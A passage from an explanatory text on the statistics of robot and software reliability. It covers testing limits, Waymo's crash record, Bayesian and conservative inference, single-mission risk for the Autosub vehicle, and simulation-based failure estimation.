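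Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If the versions failed independently, each once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an input that makes one version fail is probably difficult, so it is more likely to make the others fail too. Measuring how rarely the versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring an equally low failure rate in a single program.

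Butler and Finelli acknowledge exceptions to the fourth premise. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, and a moving robot is much closer to that. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made much longer tests possible. The doubt then is whether the test equipment, and the software that judges each answer, can be trusted.

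The fifth premise is the most open to challenge, because engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) agreed that combining evidence helps, but found that it rarely helps enough. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a cautious way to add prior knowledge to trial results, but also concludes that some targets will remain out of reach.

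Other critics reject the first premise. Some engineers think that assigning probabilities to design faults wastes effort and tempts people to deceive themselves. Others drew the opposite lesson from the 1993 argument, which is that regulators are right to certify systems on good engineering practice alone because nobody can demonstrate the number. Littlewood and Strigini reply that there is little evidence on how often good practice succeeds, and that a dispute about which practices are better is a dispute about how often the resulting systems fail. This reply is convincing, but it leaves regulators with a requirement that nobody can check before a system is used.

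The argument doesn't rule out extremely reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year, which their owners could verify because so many switches were in use. The two researchers set no fixed limit on what testing can show, although later writers often credited them with one. A basement robot that needs a 99 per cent success rate can be tested in a few weeks.

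### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the largest test so far of what repeated trials can show about a robot. In 2013, people in the United States died in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support various claims about deaths, injuries and crashes:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
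|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving the cars before release.

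Waymo released its cars gradually, so it has accumulated the miles by carrying customers. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and 271.3 million by June 2026. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would have needed more than four years to drive the miles that Waymo added in those six months.

Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but the company has not passed the first test in the table, which allows no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after another driver hit them and fled. If deaths are counted regardless of fault, this one raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

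The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. At the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, those drivers would have had about 58 such crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer, so its cars had three.

Chance could have considerably affected a count as small as three crashes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that count runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which is a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent relative to 58. Three more crashes would have lowered the headline reduction from 95 to 90 per cent.

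Chance can't plausibly explain the whole difference, but the benchmark might be wrong. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Some of Waymo's own crashes have an "unknown" severity because the company could not obtain a police report in time. But even at the pessimistic end of the interval, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high to cancel the difference.

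The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, did its own study of crashes between 2021 and 2024, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At that time companies had to report even minor scrapes that most drivers would not, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers. Allowing for chance in that count, the reduction is between about 60 and 76 per cent.

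Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. IIHS notes that the Austin sample was relatively small, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) adds that the company was still testing there. The Austin figure is weak evidence that the cars were worse than people, but it shows why an average over established cities can't guarantee the result in a new one. Waymo's later figures for Austin, over 21 million miles, show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark, but they measure a different kind of crash from the earlier comparison.

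Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven relatively few miles on freeways. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites, and TechSpot reported a recall of almost 3,900 cars that could drive into freeway construction zones. Waymo was unlikely to find that fault by driving hundreds of millions of miles on city streets.

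The software also changed along the way. Waymo combines the results of all its releases because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse. If a new release drove 20 million miles without a serious-injury crash, that record alone would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that its crash rate was at least about 30 per cent below the human benchmark. Waymo approves each release through a safety case, a structured argument that also draws on other evidence.

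### Independence and resemblance

A bound based on trials holds only if the trials are independent and the mission comes from the same range of conditions as the trials. Suppose the basement floor is wet on one day in ten, and the robot always fails on a wet floor but never on a dry one. Over many days, its success rate is 90 per cent. If the engineers run one trial on each of 30 randomly chosen days, the robot has a 4 per cent chance of passing them all. If they run all 30 on one randomly chosen day, the chance rises to 90 per cent, because the trials share the same floor condition and are no longer independent.

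*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes other reasons why failures cluster. One failure can corrupt a program's memory and make the next more likely, or a sudden change in driving conditions can cause a series of mistakes. Failures can also cluster across a fleet, as when the power cut in San Francisco affected many of Waymo's cars at once.

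Salako and Zhao also found that, in some cases, a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. This is probably because a failure followed by a long run of successes is evidence that failures don't come in clusters. A perfect record provides no such evidence, so the system may not have reached its first cluster yet.

It is harder to establish that the trials resemble the mission. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure always applies to a product in a particular environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. A vendor whose robot succeeds 299 times in the vendor's own basement has evidence about its reliability in that basement. If the robot instead succeeded in one trial in each of 299 randomly chosen office basements, the 99 per cent bound would apply to office basements in general,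 but not to a ship's hold.

A new software version also breaks the premise, since the earlier trials tested a different robot. Zhao and colleagues describe a possible exception. If a simple, separate safety system prevents most accidents and stays unchanged, the accident rate may remain roughly constant while the main software changes. The engineers would need evidence that the safety system prevents accidents from the new software's mistakes as well as it did from the old software's.

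### Bounds for learned controllers

Training a controller creates a problem similar to stopping early. Engineers adjust the controller until it does well in a set of training environments, so its results there make it look better than it is. Suppose they compare 1,000 controllers in ten environments, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success in each environment. There is a 62 per cent chance that at least one controller succeeds in all ten. An engineer who picked that controller and applied the trial-count formula would claim a success rate of at least 74 per cent.

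The simplest solution is to test the finished controller in new environments, where the formula is valid. PAC-Bayes bounds instead use the training results themselves. The name combines "probably approximately correct", a term from machine learning theory, with "Bayes", because the method begins with a distribution chosen in advance.

Before training, the engineer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over possible controllers. Training replaces it with another distribution, P, which favours controllers that performed well. For each mission, the robot draws a controller at random from P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training environments, a common form of the bound states that

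true failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P₀), measures how far training moved the distribution. It is zero if P and P₀ are the same. A controller that has adapted closely to its training environments usually has a larger divergence, and so a larger penalty.

If the robot fails in 5 per cent of 1,000 training environments, with a divergence of 10 and a δ of 0.01, the penalty is 9.7 percentage points and the guaranteed success rate is about 85 per cent. A divergence of 50 would lower that rate to 78 per cent, while 10,000 environments with a divergence of 10 would raise it to 92 per cent. The bound is often loose. If the robot also failed in 5 per cent of 1,000 new test environments, the ordinary method would guarantee about 93 per cent at the same confidence level, but the engineers would need those extra environments.

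Majumdar, Farid and Sonar used this approach for the small drone in the corridor of cardboard cylinders. To support their guarantee of 88.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence with real flights alone, they would have needed 25 straight successes, or 53 flights with two failures. They made only 20 flights, and two failed.

The training environments supplied the missing evidence, on the assumption that the real corridor came from the same distribution. If the real cylinders stood closer together or the drone turned more slowly than in training, the true failure rate could exceed the bound, because the formula does not account for such differences.

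## Missions that happen once

VIPARS gave the biohazard search an 85 per cent chance of success, and the researchers could compare that figure with the results of 106 trials. An operator who sends a robot after a real weapon gets only one result, which cannot show whether 85 per cent was accurate.

### What 85 per cent could mean

An 85% success figure could be a frequency, meaning that over a long series of similar missions, the robot would succeed about 85 times in 100. Trials measure this directly. But a frequency describes a group of missions, so someone has to decide which missions to include.

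The probability of success could instead be a degree of belief, which can apply to a single mission without a collection of similar ones. Someone whose belief is 85 per cent would regard 85p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the robot succeeds. Such beliefs still have to obey the rules of probability. If the same person also paid 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if the robot fails, they would have spent £1.15 on two tickets that together always pay £1. The rules exclude that combination, but they don't determine the probability of success, so two well-informed people could assign 85 and 60 per cent to the same mission.

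Some philosophers treat probability as a property of the physical setup, called a propensity. A loaded die tends to land on one side even if someone throws it only once, and the robot, its program and the building might together have a similar tendency to produce success. On this view, an 85 per cent chance of success is a fact about the world, and an analyst can get it wrong. But it is hard to say what the setup includes. If the description covers the exact position of the weapon, the state of the floor and every sensor error, the result may be practically settled, and the probability is then close to 0 or 1. The probability can be a figure like 85 per cent only when the description leaves some of these details open.

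Real predictions usually mix probabilities that describe frequencies with probabilities that describe what the analyst knows. Motor error varies from run to run, so a frequency describes it well. Whether the basement floor is wet tonight is already settled, so a "10 per cent chance of a wet floor" describes the analyst's knowledge. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) separates uncertainty in the world from uncertainty in people's beliefs about it. Strigini (2023) remarked that people may accept that "safe" only means a low probability of accidents, yet feel uneasy about putting a probability on their doubt about that probability.

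For a single mission, the two kinds of uncertainty count equally toward the risk of failure. A robot that fails on one run in ten because of motor noise is as risky as one that always fails in one building in ten, if nobody has inspected the building. However, inspecting the building beforehand can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty.

### The reference-class problem

Suppose the robot's log contains 200 earlier searches, and tonight's mission is a basement search with the current software on a wet floor. The log might look like this:

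| Earlier searches | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All searches | 170 of 200 | 85% | 79 to 89% |
| In basements | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55 to 82% |
| With the current software | 46 of 50 | 92% | 81 to 97% |
| In basements with wet floors | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17 to 69% |

Tonight's mission belongs to all four classes, so the operator doesn't know whether to expect 40 per cent or 92 per cent, even though every row of the log is correct. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

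The natural rule of using the narrowest class that has data has two problems. Narrow classes have few members, so their rates are uncertain, and the narrowest contains only tonight's mission. The rule also doesn't determine whether to use missions in basements or missions with current software, because neither class contains the other.

Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem affect the other interpretations of probability, including degrees of belief, although many philosophers have treated it as a defect of the frequency reading. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies similarly to a proposal that doctors should treat probabilities for individual patients as degrees of belief. The doctor still has to decide which facts about the patient should shape the belief. Similarly,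 an operator whose degree of belief is 70 per cent because the site is a basement needs a reason for ignoring the software.

A University of Kent blog describes the legal scholar Edward Cheng's proposal to choose between classes with statistical tools such as Akaike's information criterion. The criterion scores a model as 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of rates the model estimates and L is the probability it gives to the recorded results. Lower scores are better, so an extra rate is justified only if it improves the fit to the log enough to offset the increase in k. A single rate for all 200 searches scores 171.1, while separate rates for basements and other sites score 165.4, so the criterion favours treating basements separately. But it can compare only distinctions that someone recorded. If the people who hid the weapon have blocked the hallway, and nobody has ever blocked it before,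 the log contains no class for that situation.

### How prior knowledge enters

An operator without a suitable class usually still knows something. Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent sure that conditions at the site are ordinary, in which case the robot fails 1 per cent of the time. They give a 10 per cent chance to bad conditions, such as a wet floor, that would make it fail 30 per cent of the time. The predicted chance of success is

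0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.961.

The engineers then run ten trials, and the robot succeeds in all of them. If the trials would have exposed the bad conditions, this is informative. A robot in ordinary conditions passes ten trials with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, and a robot in bad conditions with probability 0.70¹⁰, or 0.028. Bayes' rule multiplies each belief by the matching figure and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

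0.9 × 0.904 / (0.9 × 0.904 + 0.1 × 0.028) = 0.997

The engineers should now be 99.7 per cent sure that conditions are ordinary, and the predicted chance of success rises to 98.9 per cent.

If the bad conditions exist only at the real site, the ten trials took place in ordinary conditions. The robot would pass them all with probability 0.904 whether the site is good or bad, so the beliefs stay at 90 and 10 per cent and the prediction stays at 96.1 per cent. Even a thousand clean trials would not change the doubt about the site, but someone could remove most of it in a minute by measuring the floor there.

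The same arithmetic applies to much safer machines. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, supposes that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, while the other 10 per cent have one in a hundred. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model then faces an accident risk of about one in a thousand per flight. Nearly all of this risk comes from the chance that the safety claim is wrong, so making the good models ten times safer would hardly change it. If engineers could also show, as a backup claim, that even a model with a faulty main argument has at most one accident in 10,000 flights, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

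### Reasoning from the worst prior

The 30 per cent in the robot example is hard to defend. Nobody has seen the bad conditions, so they might make the robot fail half the time or always. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires even more, a complete prior distribution that gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Analysts often pick one for mathematical convenience. That choice can determine the answer when the data contain no failures, although it matters little when there are many.

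Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and their colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. Infinitely many prior distributions fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one that leads to the worst conclusion.

The simplest result comes from Bishop and colleagues. An expert is 90 per cent sure that the robot's failure rate is at most 1 per cent, and will not say anything more. The worst case consistent with this belief has two parts. Where the expert is right, the failure rate is as high as the claim allows, exactly 1 per cent. Where the expert is wrong, the robot always fails. The chance of failure on the mission is therefore at most

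0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109,

and the chance of success is at least 89.1 per cent. For a claimed failure rate y and a doubt x, the bound is (1 − x)y + x, or x + y − xy.

This bound is never smaller than the expert's doubt. An expert who wants to promise at most one failure in 1,000 must be 99.91 per cent sure that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues call the result too conservative to be useful without operating evidence.

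Clean trials improve it quickly, because a robot that always fails could not have passed any. After n clean trials the worst prior puts the doubt at some intermediate failure rate z, high enough to be dangerous but low enough for a clean record to be believable. The bound on failure becomes

[(1 − x)y(1 − y)ⁿ + xz(1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ],

with z chosen to make it as large as possible. For the same expert and ten clean trials, the worst z is about 10 per cent, and the guaranteed chance of success rises from 89.1 to 98.6 per cent. As before, this holds only if the trials resemble the mission. If the danger exists only at the site, the guarantee stays at 89.1.

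Further trials without a failure raise the figure towards 99 per cent but never past it, because the expert stated no belief about failure rates below 1 per cent. To get past 99 per cent, the expert could add a belief that the system might have no faults. Bishop and colleagues think that, for a very simple system, real experts would find this belief easier to support than a precise claim about a tiny failure rate.

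The worst prior depends on what the assessor wants to know. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the case where a system must succeed several times in a row. If the mission consists of ten searches like the trials, their formula gives a chance of at least 88.1 per cent that all ten succeed. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for one quantity to bound another gives answers that are too optimistic, even though each step looks cautious.

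### The driverless-car calculation again

Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death ignored everything known about a car before it went on the road. Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with a prior belief. They supposed that developers aim for cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and that an assessor is 90 per cent sure they have succeeded. The worst prior puts the 90 per cent exactly at that target rate, ε, and the remaining 10 per cent just above the human rate, p. After n miles without a death, the probability that the cars are at least as safe as people is

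0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn)).

The probability that the claim is true, given the assessor's beliefs, reaches 95 per cent after 69 million miles. An assessor who was only 10 per cent sure beforehand that the target was met would need 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles supports a slightly different statement, because their 95 per cent is a confidence level rather than the probability that the claim is true.

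With 43 recorded deaths, supporting a claim that autonomous vehicles are 20 per cent safer than human drivers requires about 5 billion miles by a classical calculation and 79 billion by the conservative one. The worst prior here places the assessor's 90 per cent probability on a death rate of one in a quadrillion miles, the lowest the researchers allowed, at which 43 deaths would be almost impossible. If they had set that limit at one in a trillion, the requirement would have been about 45 billion miles. Because the total changes by 34 billion miles depending on a limit nobody can measure, it is a poor guide to how much testing is enough, although the claim is out of reach under either limit.

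Zhao and colleagues also considered a move to a new city, which is similar to a robot arriving at an unfamiliar site. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the cars need no further driving. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, they need another 19 million miles there, and at 80 per cent they need about 170 million.

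Strigini (2025) wrote in a December discussion of Kalra and Paddock's work on the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mailing list that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it". He compared the problem to certifying a new type of airliner, where the regulator knows from statistics that most large airliners have been safe but has to decide whether this type is one of the rare exceptions.

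Car companies can gather some of the evidence that their cars are safe by starting with a small fleet. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how fast a fleet can grow if each period of safe driving has to justify the next. A robot sent to find one weapon runs only one mission, so confidence in it depends almost entirely on what its engineers knew beforehand.

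### The objection that the prior is a guess

If the 90 per cent was a guess, so are the 69 million miles, and a company under time pressure is likely to guess high. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less real-world driving. Even priors meant to express ignorance differ. A flat prior gives all failure rates equal weight, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near zero.

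Defenders of conservative inference can answer that the trial-count formula also relies on a guess, but an unstated one. An engineer who applies the formula to a mission assumes that the mission resembles the trials, without assigning a probability to that assumption. Conservative inference states the doubt as a number, so anyone who disagrees with the 90 per cent can substitute their own figure. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) also suggest, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, that companies and regulators could gather evidence by studying how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong, and how badly.

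That would bring the prior closer to a measurement, but it also brings back the problem of choosing a reference class, because someone must decide which past claims resemble this one. The reply therefore answers the charge that the method is arbitrary, but it doesn't make the prior objective. The method also protects only against beliefs that the assessor left out. If the stated 90 per cent is too high, the result isn't a true worst case.

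Evidence from the mission can reveal a bad prior. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) proposes a check for observations that conflict with what the engineers expected. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023), Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues simulated an underwater robot that cleans the mooring chains of floating wind turbines and updates its predictions as it works. Failed cleaning attempts are common, so the robot learns their rate from experience. Catastrophic damage should never happen, so the robot estimates that risk from a few stated bounds and the time that has passed without damage. At one chain, all eight of the robot's possible plans initially met the limits on risk and energy. Seven met them after one failed attempt and only five after a second, before the third attempt succeeded.

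### Autosub under the ice

Engineers at Britain's National Oceanography Centre had to make such a prediction for Autosub, a torpedo-shaped underwater vehicle that travels without a cable. A vehicle with a serious fault can usually float to the surface and wait for a ship, but not when it is under an ice shelf hundreds of metres thick. Autosub2 was lost beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica in 2005, and its successor, Autosub3, was due to explore the water beneath Pine Island Glacier in early 2009.

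The engineers had a long record of faults but almost no record of losses. To estimate the risk of loss from those faults, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, asked eight specialists in underwater vehicles to assess 63 faults and incidents from the vehicle's history. The specialists judged how likely each one would have been to cause a loss in a given environment. A fault that only disrupted work off the English coast might have caused the loss of the vehicle under a glacier. In the terms of the reference-class problem, the specialists were using evidence from one class of missions to estimate risk in another.

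The researchers then estimated how the chance of survival falls with distance by adapting the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. If nᵢ missions in the record got at least as far as the distance at which fault i happened, and the experts gave that fault a probability pᵢ of causing a loss, the estimated chance of surviving beyond that distance is multiplied by 1 − pᵢ/nᵢ.

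A small invented record shows how this works. Ten missions all reached 5 km, where one had a fault that the experts rate at 0.2. Five of them went on to 30 km, and one of these had a fault at 20 km rated at 0.5. The estimated chance of surviving a 30 km mission is

(1 − 0.2/10) × (1 − 0.5/5) = 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882.

For a campaign of six such missions, with independent risks, it is 0.882⁶, or 47 per cent.

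The result depends heavily on which experts give the estimate. If the 0.5 were the average of one group who said 0.1 and another who said 0.9, the optimists would estimate 78 per cent for the campaign and the pessimists 27 per cent. Reporting only the average would hide a disagreement large enough to decide whether the campaign goes ahead.

In the centre's risk-management process, the vehicle's owner sets an acceptable probability of loss beforehand, and the engineers compare their estimate with it. If the owner of the invented vehicle would accept at most a 25 per cent chance of loss, the campaign with a 53 per cent chance could not proceed as planned. The engineers could shorten the missions or repair the cause of the worse fault. If, after a repair, the experts lowered their rating for that fault from 0.5 to 0.05, rather than to zero, to allow for a faulty repair, the risk of loss would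 fall to 17 per cent.

Griffiths (2009) reports in *Results of Expert Judgments* that the risk estimate was an important factor in managing the campaign. Autosub3 completed six missions beneath the glacier, covering about 500 km, and returned from all of them.

A vehicle's safe return from a few missions is only weak support for an estimate of its risk of loss. A vehicle with a 5 per cent risk of loss per mission would survive six missions 74 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for one with a 20 per cent risk. Six safe returns are therefore about three times as likely for the safer vehicle, which should count as some evidence of the lower risk but not settle the question. Without other evidence, six safe returns support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the survival rate is at least 61 per cent per mission, but no higher.

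The method may also miss causes that never appear in a fault log. In *Fuzzy system dynamics risk analysis (FuSDRA) of autonomous underwater vehicle operations*, Loh, Brito and colleagues (2023) criticise existing analyses for focusing on technical factors and neglecting organisational ones. An inexperienced crew or a rushed schedule could raise the risk of every fault at once.

### Scoring predictions across many missions

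One mission can refute a prediction only if the prediction was 0 or 100 per cent. A series of missions can test whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events given an 85 per cent chance happen about 85 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The missions can all differ, as long as the same forecaster or method produced the predictions.

If a method predicts an 85 per cent chance of success for each of 100 independent missions, about 85 should succeed, with a standard deviation of 3.6. A result of 70 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. With 20 missions the test is much weaker, because even if the method were perfectly calibrated, 70 per cent or fewer (at most 14) would succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

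Calibration alone doesn't make predictions useful. Suppose half of all buildings are easy, with a 95 per cent success rate, and half are hard, with 45 per cent. A forecaster who says 70 per cent every time is calibrated but can't tell an operator which building to avoid. The Brier score penalises this by taking the square of the difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better. The forecaster who always says 70 per cent averages 0.21, while one who recognises the two kinds of building averages about 0.15. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

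Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that large numbers of predictions also ease the reference-class problem. If two analysts predict 85 and 60 per cent for the same 100 missions because they chose different classes, the results will count heavily against at least one of them. The problem remains for a single mission, where both predictions could be defended whatever happens.

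High-consequence missions are rarely repeated often enough to check a predicted failure rate. Checking a prediction of one failure in 1,000 takes thousands of results, but attempts to land on Mars come only a few times a decade. Zhao and colleagues note a similar gap in software, where researchers who forecast failures with statistical models have rarely tested those models at confidence levels as high as 99 per cent.

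When a mission happens only once, engineers can score the same method's predictions on lower-stakes missions. VIPARS has a limited record of this kind. Its predictions were close for the waypoint mission and the biohazard search, but far off for a tight deadline. An operator could reasonably trust its next prediction about distance more than one about time, though this record is weaker evidence for predictions about a flooded basement that someone has barricaded.

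## Simulation as evidence

A simulator can produce thousands of results overnight, but VIPARS can build a track record only as fast as someone runs real missions to compare with its predictions.

In Monte Carlo simulation, each run draws new random values for the uncertain quantities, such as floor grip, bin positions and sensor noise. The share of runs that fail is an estimate of the failure rate.

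### Sampling error and model error

That share differs from the simulator's own failure rate, the one that infinitely many runs would give, because of luck in the random draws. This difference is sampling error. For a simulator with failure rate p, its typical size after N runs is √(p(1 − p)/N), so a hundred times as many runs make it ten times smaller. If the simulated robot fails 5 per cent of the time, the 95 per cent margins are:

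| Simulated runs | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | ± 4.3 |
| 10,000 | ± 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | ± 0.043 |

Model error, here the sim-to-real gap, is the difference between the simulated and real failure rates. Suppose every simulated floor is dry, and the robot fails on 5 per cent of dry floors. If one real basement in ten has a wet floor, on which the robot always fails, the real failure rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 per cent. A million simulated runs would measure the 5 per cent almost exactly but still underestimate the real rate by 9.5 percentage points.

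The two errors combine in a simple way:

average squared error = p(1 − p)/N + (p − real failure rate)²

Only the first term contains N, and in this example the second term is already larger by the sixth run. An engineer with spare time would therefore do better to test on the floor than to run more simulations. The margin that simulation software prints covers only the first term, so a badly wrong simulator can produce a very narrow margin.

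An engineer who suspects that some floors are wet can add wet floors to the simulator, but then has to specify their share. The predicted failure rate is 9.75 per cent if 5 per cent of floors are wet, and 24 per cent if 20 per cent are. Repeating the simulation with different shares shows that the true share is worth finding out, but doesn't reveal what it is.

### Searching for rare failures

Ordinary Monte Carlo is a slow way to study rare failures. It may need billions of runs when the failure rate is near one in a billion, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes faster methods for finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures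 occur.

In importance sampling, the engineer makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than in reality, then weights each run to correct for the change. If a condition has probability p in the original model and q in the altered one, the weight is p/q.

Say that one run in 1,000 has a puddle at the end of the hallway, that the robot fails half the time when there is a puddle, and that it never fails otherwise. The failure rate is 1 in 2,000. In 10,000 ordinary runs the engineer would see about five failures, too few for a good estimate. If half the runs have a puddle instead, about 2,500 fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

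2,500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0005,

which is the same 1 in 2,000. The typical error falls from 45 per cent of the answer to less than 2 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need nearly 7 million runs to do as well.

However, the engineer has to know where the failures are. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that overlooking one kind of failure can produce an estimate of the failure rate that looks precise but is far too low. Their example has failures at both ends of a bell curve. The curve could represent a robot's sideways drift, with one wall 4 standard deviations to the right and another 3 to the left. An engineer who knows only about the right-hand wall centres the simulated drift there. Half the runs then hit that wall, and the estimate settles at about 3 failures in 100,000.

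The real figure is about 138 in 100,000, because drifting 3 standard deviations to the left is much more common. In the altered simulator, the chance of drifting that far left is about one in a trillion per run, so a million runs would almost certainly contain no example, and nothing in the results would look wrong.

Drawing half the runs from the original bell curve would prevent this mistake, because the overlooked failure is common enough that about 675 of those 500,000 runs would hit the left-hand wall. Arief and colleagues propose a more general remedy, in which a neural network learns a region that encloses all the failures and importance sampling then measures the whole region. This gives an upper bound that may be too cautious, and the region is guaranteed to include every failure only if the failures have a particular geometric shape. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification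 of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) instead gives an importance-sampling estimate a confidence bound that holds for a limited number of runs.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats the search as a game against the system under test. At every time step, a learning program chooses the disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. It scores points for causing a failure, and more if the disturbances were likely. Likelihood matters because some failures teach engineers very little. For example, an oncoming driver can always swerve into a car's lane at the last moment, and no design can prevent that collision.

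Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. They searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for near-collisions and reported what they found to the developers. They also used another version of the method to search for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not.

Such a search might find no failures because there are none or because it missed them. Lee and colleagues say that methods of this kind generally can't prove the absence of failures, and Corso and colleagues add that covering every possibility in a black-box system may take infinitely many samples. A search that finds no failures doesn't support an ordinary statistical bound either, because the trial-count formula requires a random sample and the search program selected the runs.

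Even a search that finds the most likely failure leaves the total risk unknown. A simulator could contain one failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and 500 others with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each. Fixing the first would remove only about 2 per cent of the risk.

### From simulated runs to a bound on the real robot

Statisticians have several ways to get from simulated results to a claim about the real robot. The simplest is to assume a limit on how wrong the simulator can be. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, count the failures in a set of independent simulated runs, calculate an upper bound on the simulator's failure rate in the usual way, and add an allowance, α:

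real failure rate ≤ bound on the simulated failure rate + α

The premise is that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by no more than α. If α is 5 percentage points, 299 simulated runs without a failure bound the real failure rate at 6 per cent, and a million bound it at 5.0003 per cent. Runs beyond the first few hundred therefore make little practical difference.

The same method can bound a mission's duration. After simulating 59 trips down the hallway, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of simulated trips would take no longer than the slowest of the 59. To make the same claim about real trips with an allowance of 4 points, the engineer needs 299 runs, enough to cover 99 per cent of simulated trips. With an allowance of 5 points or more, no number of runs is enough, because the engineer would have to cover every simulated trip.

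Vincent and colleagues tested their bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots. They varied the noise in the robot's starting position to imitate a gap between simulation and reality. The failure bounds held as often as guaranteed whenever the gap stayed within the allowance α. These tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how to choose α for a real machine, which the researchers admit "may be challenging". The researchers also report no saving in real trials, since their method doesn't use any.

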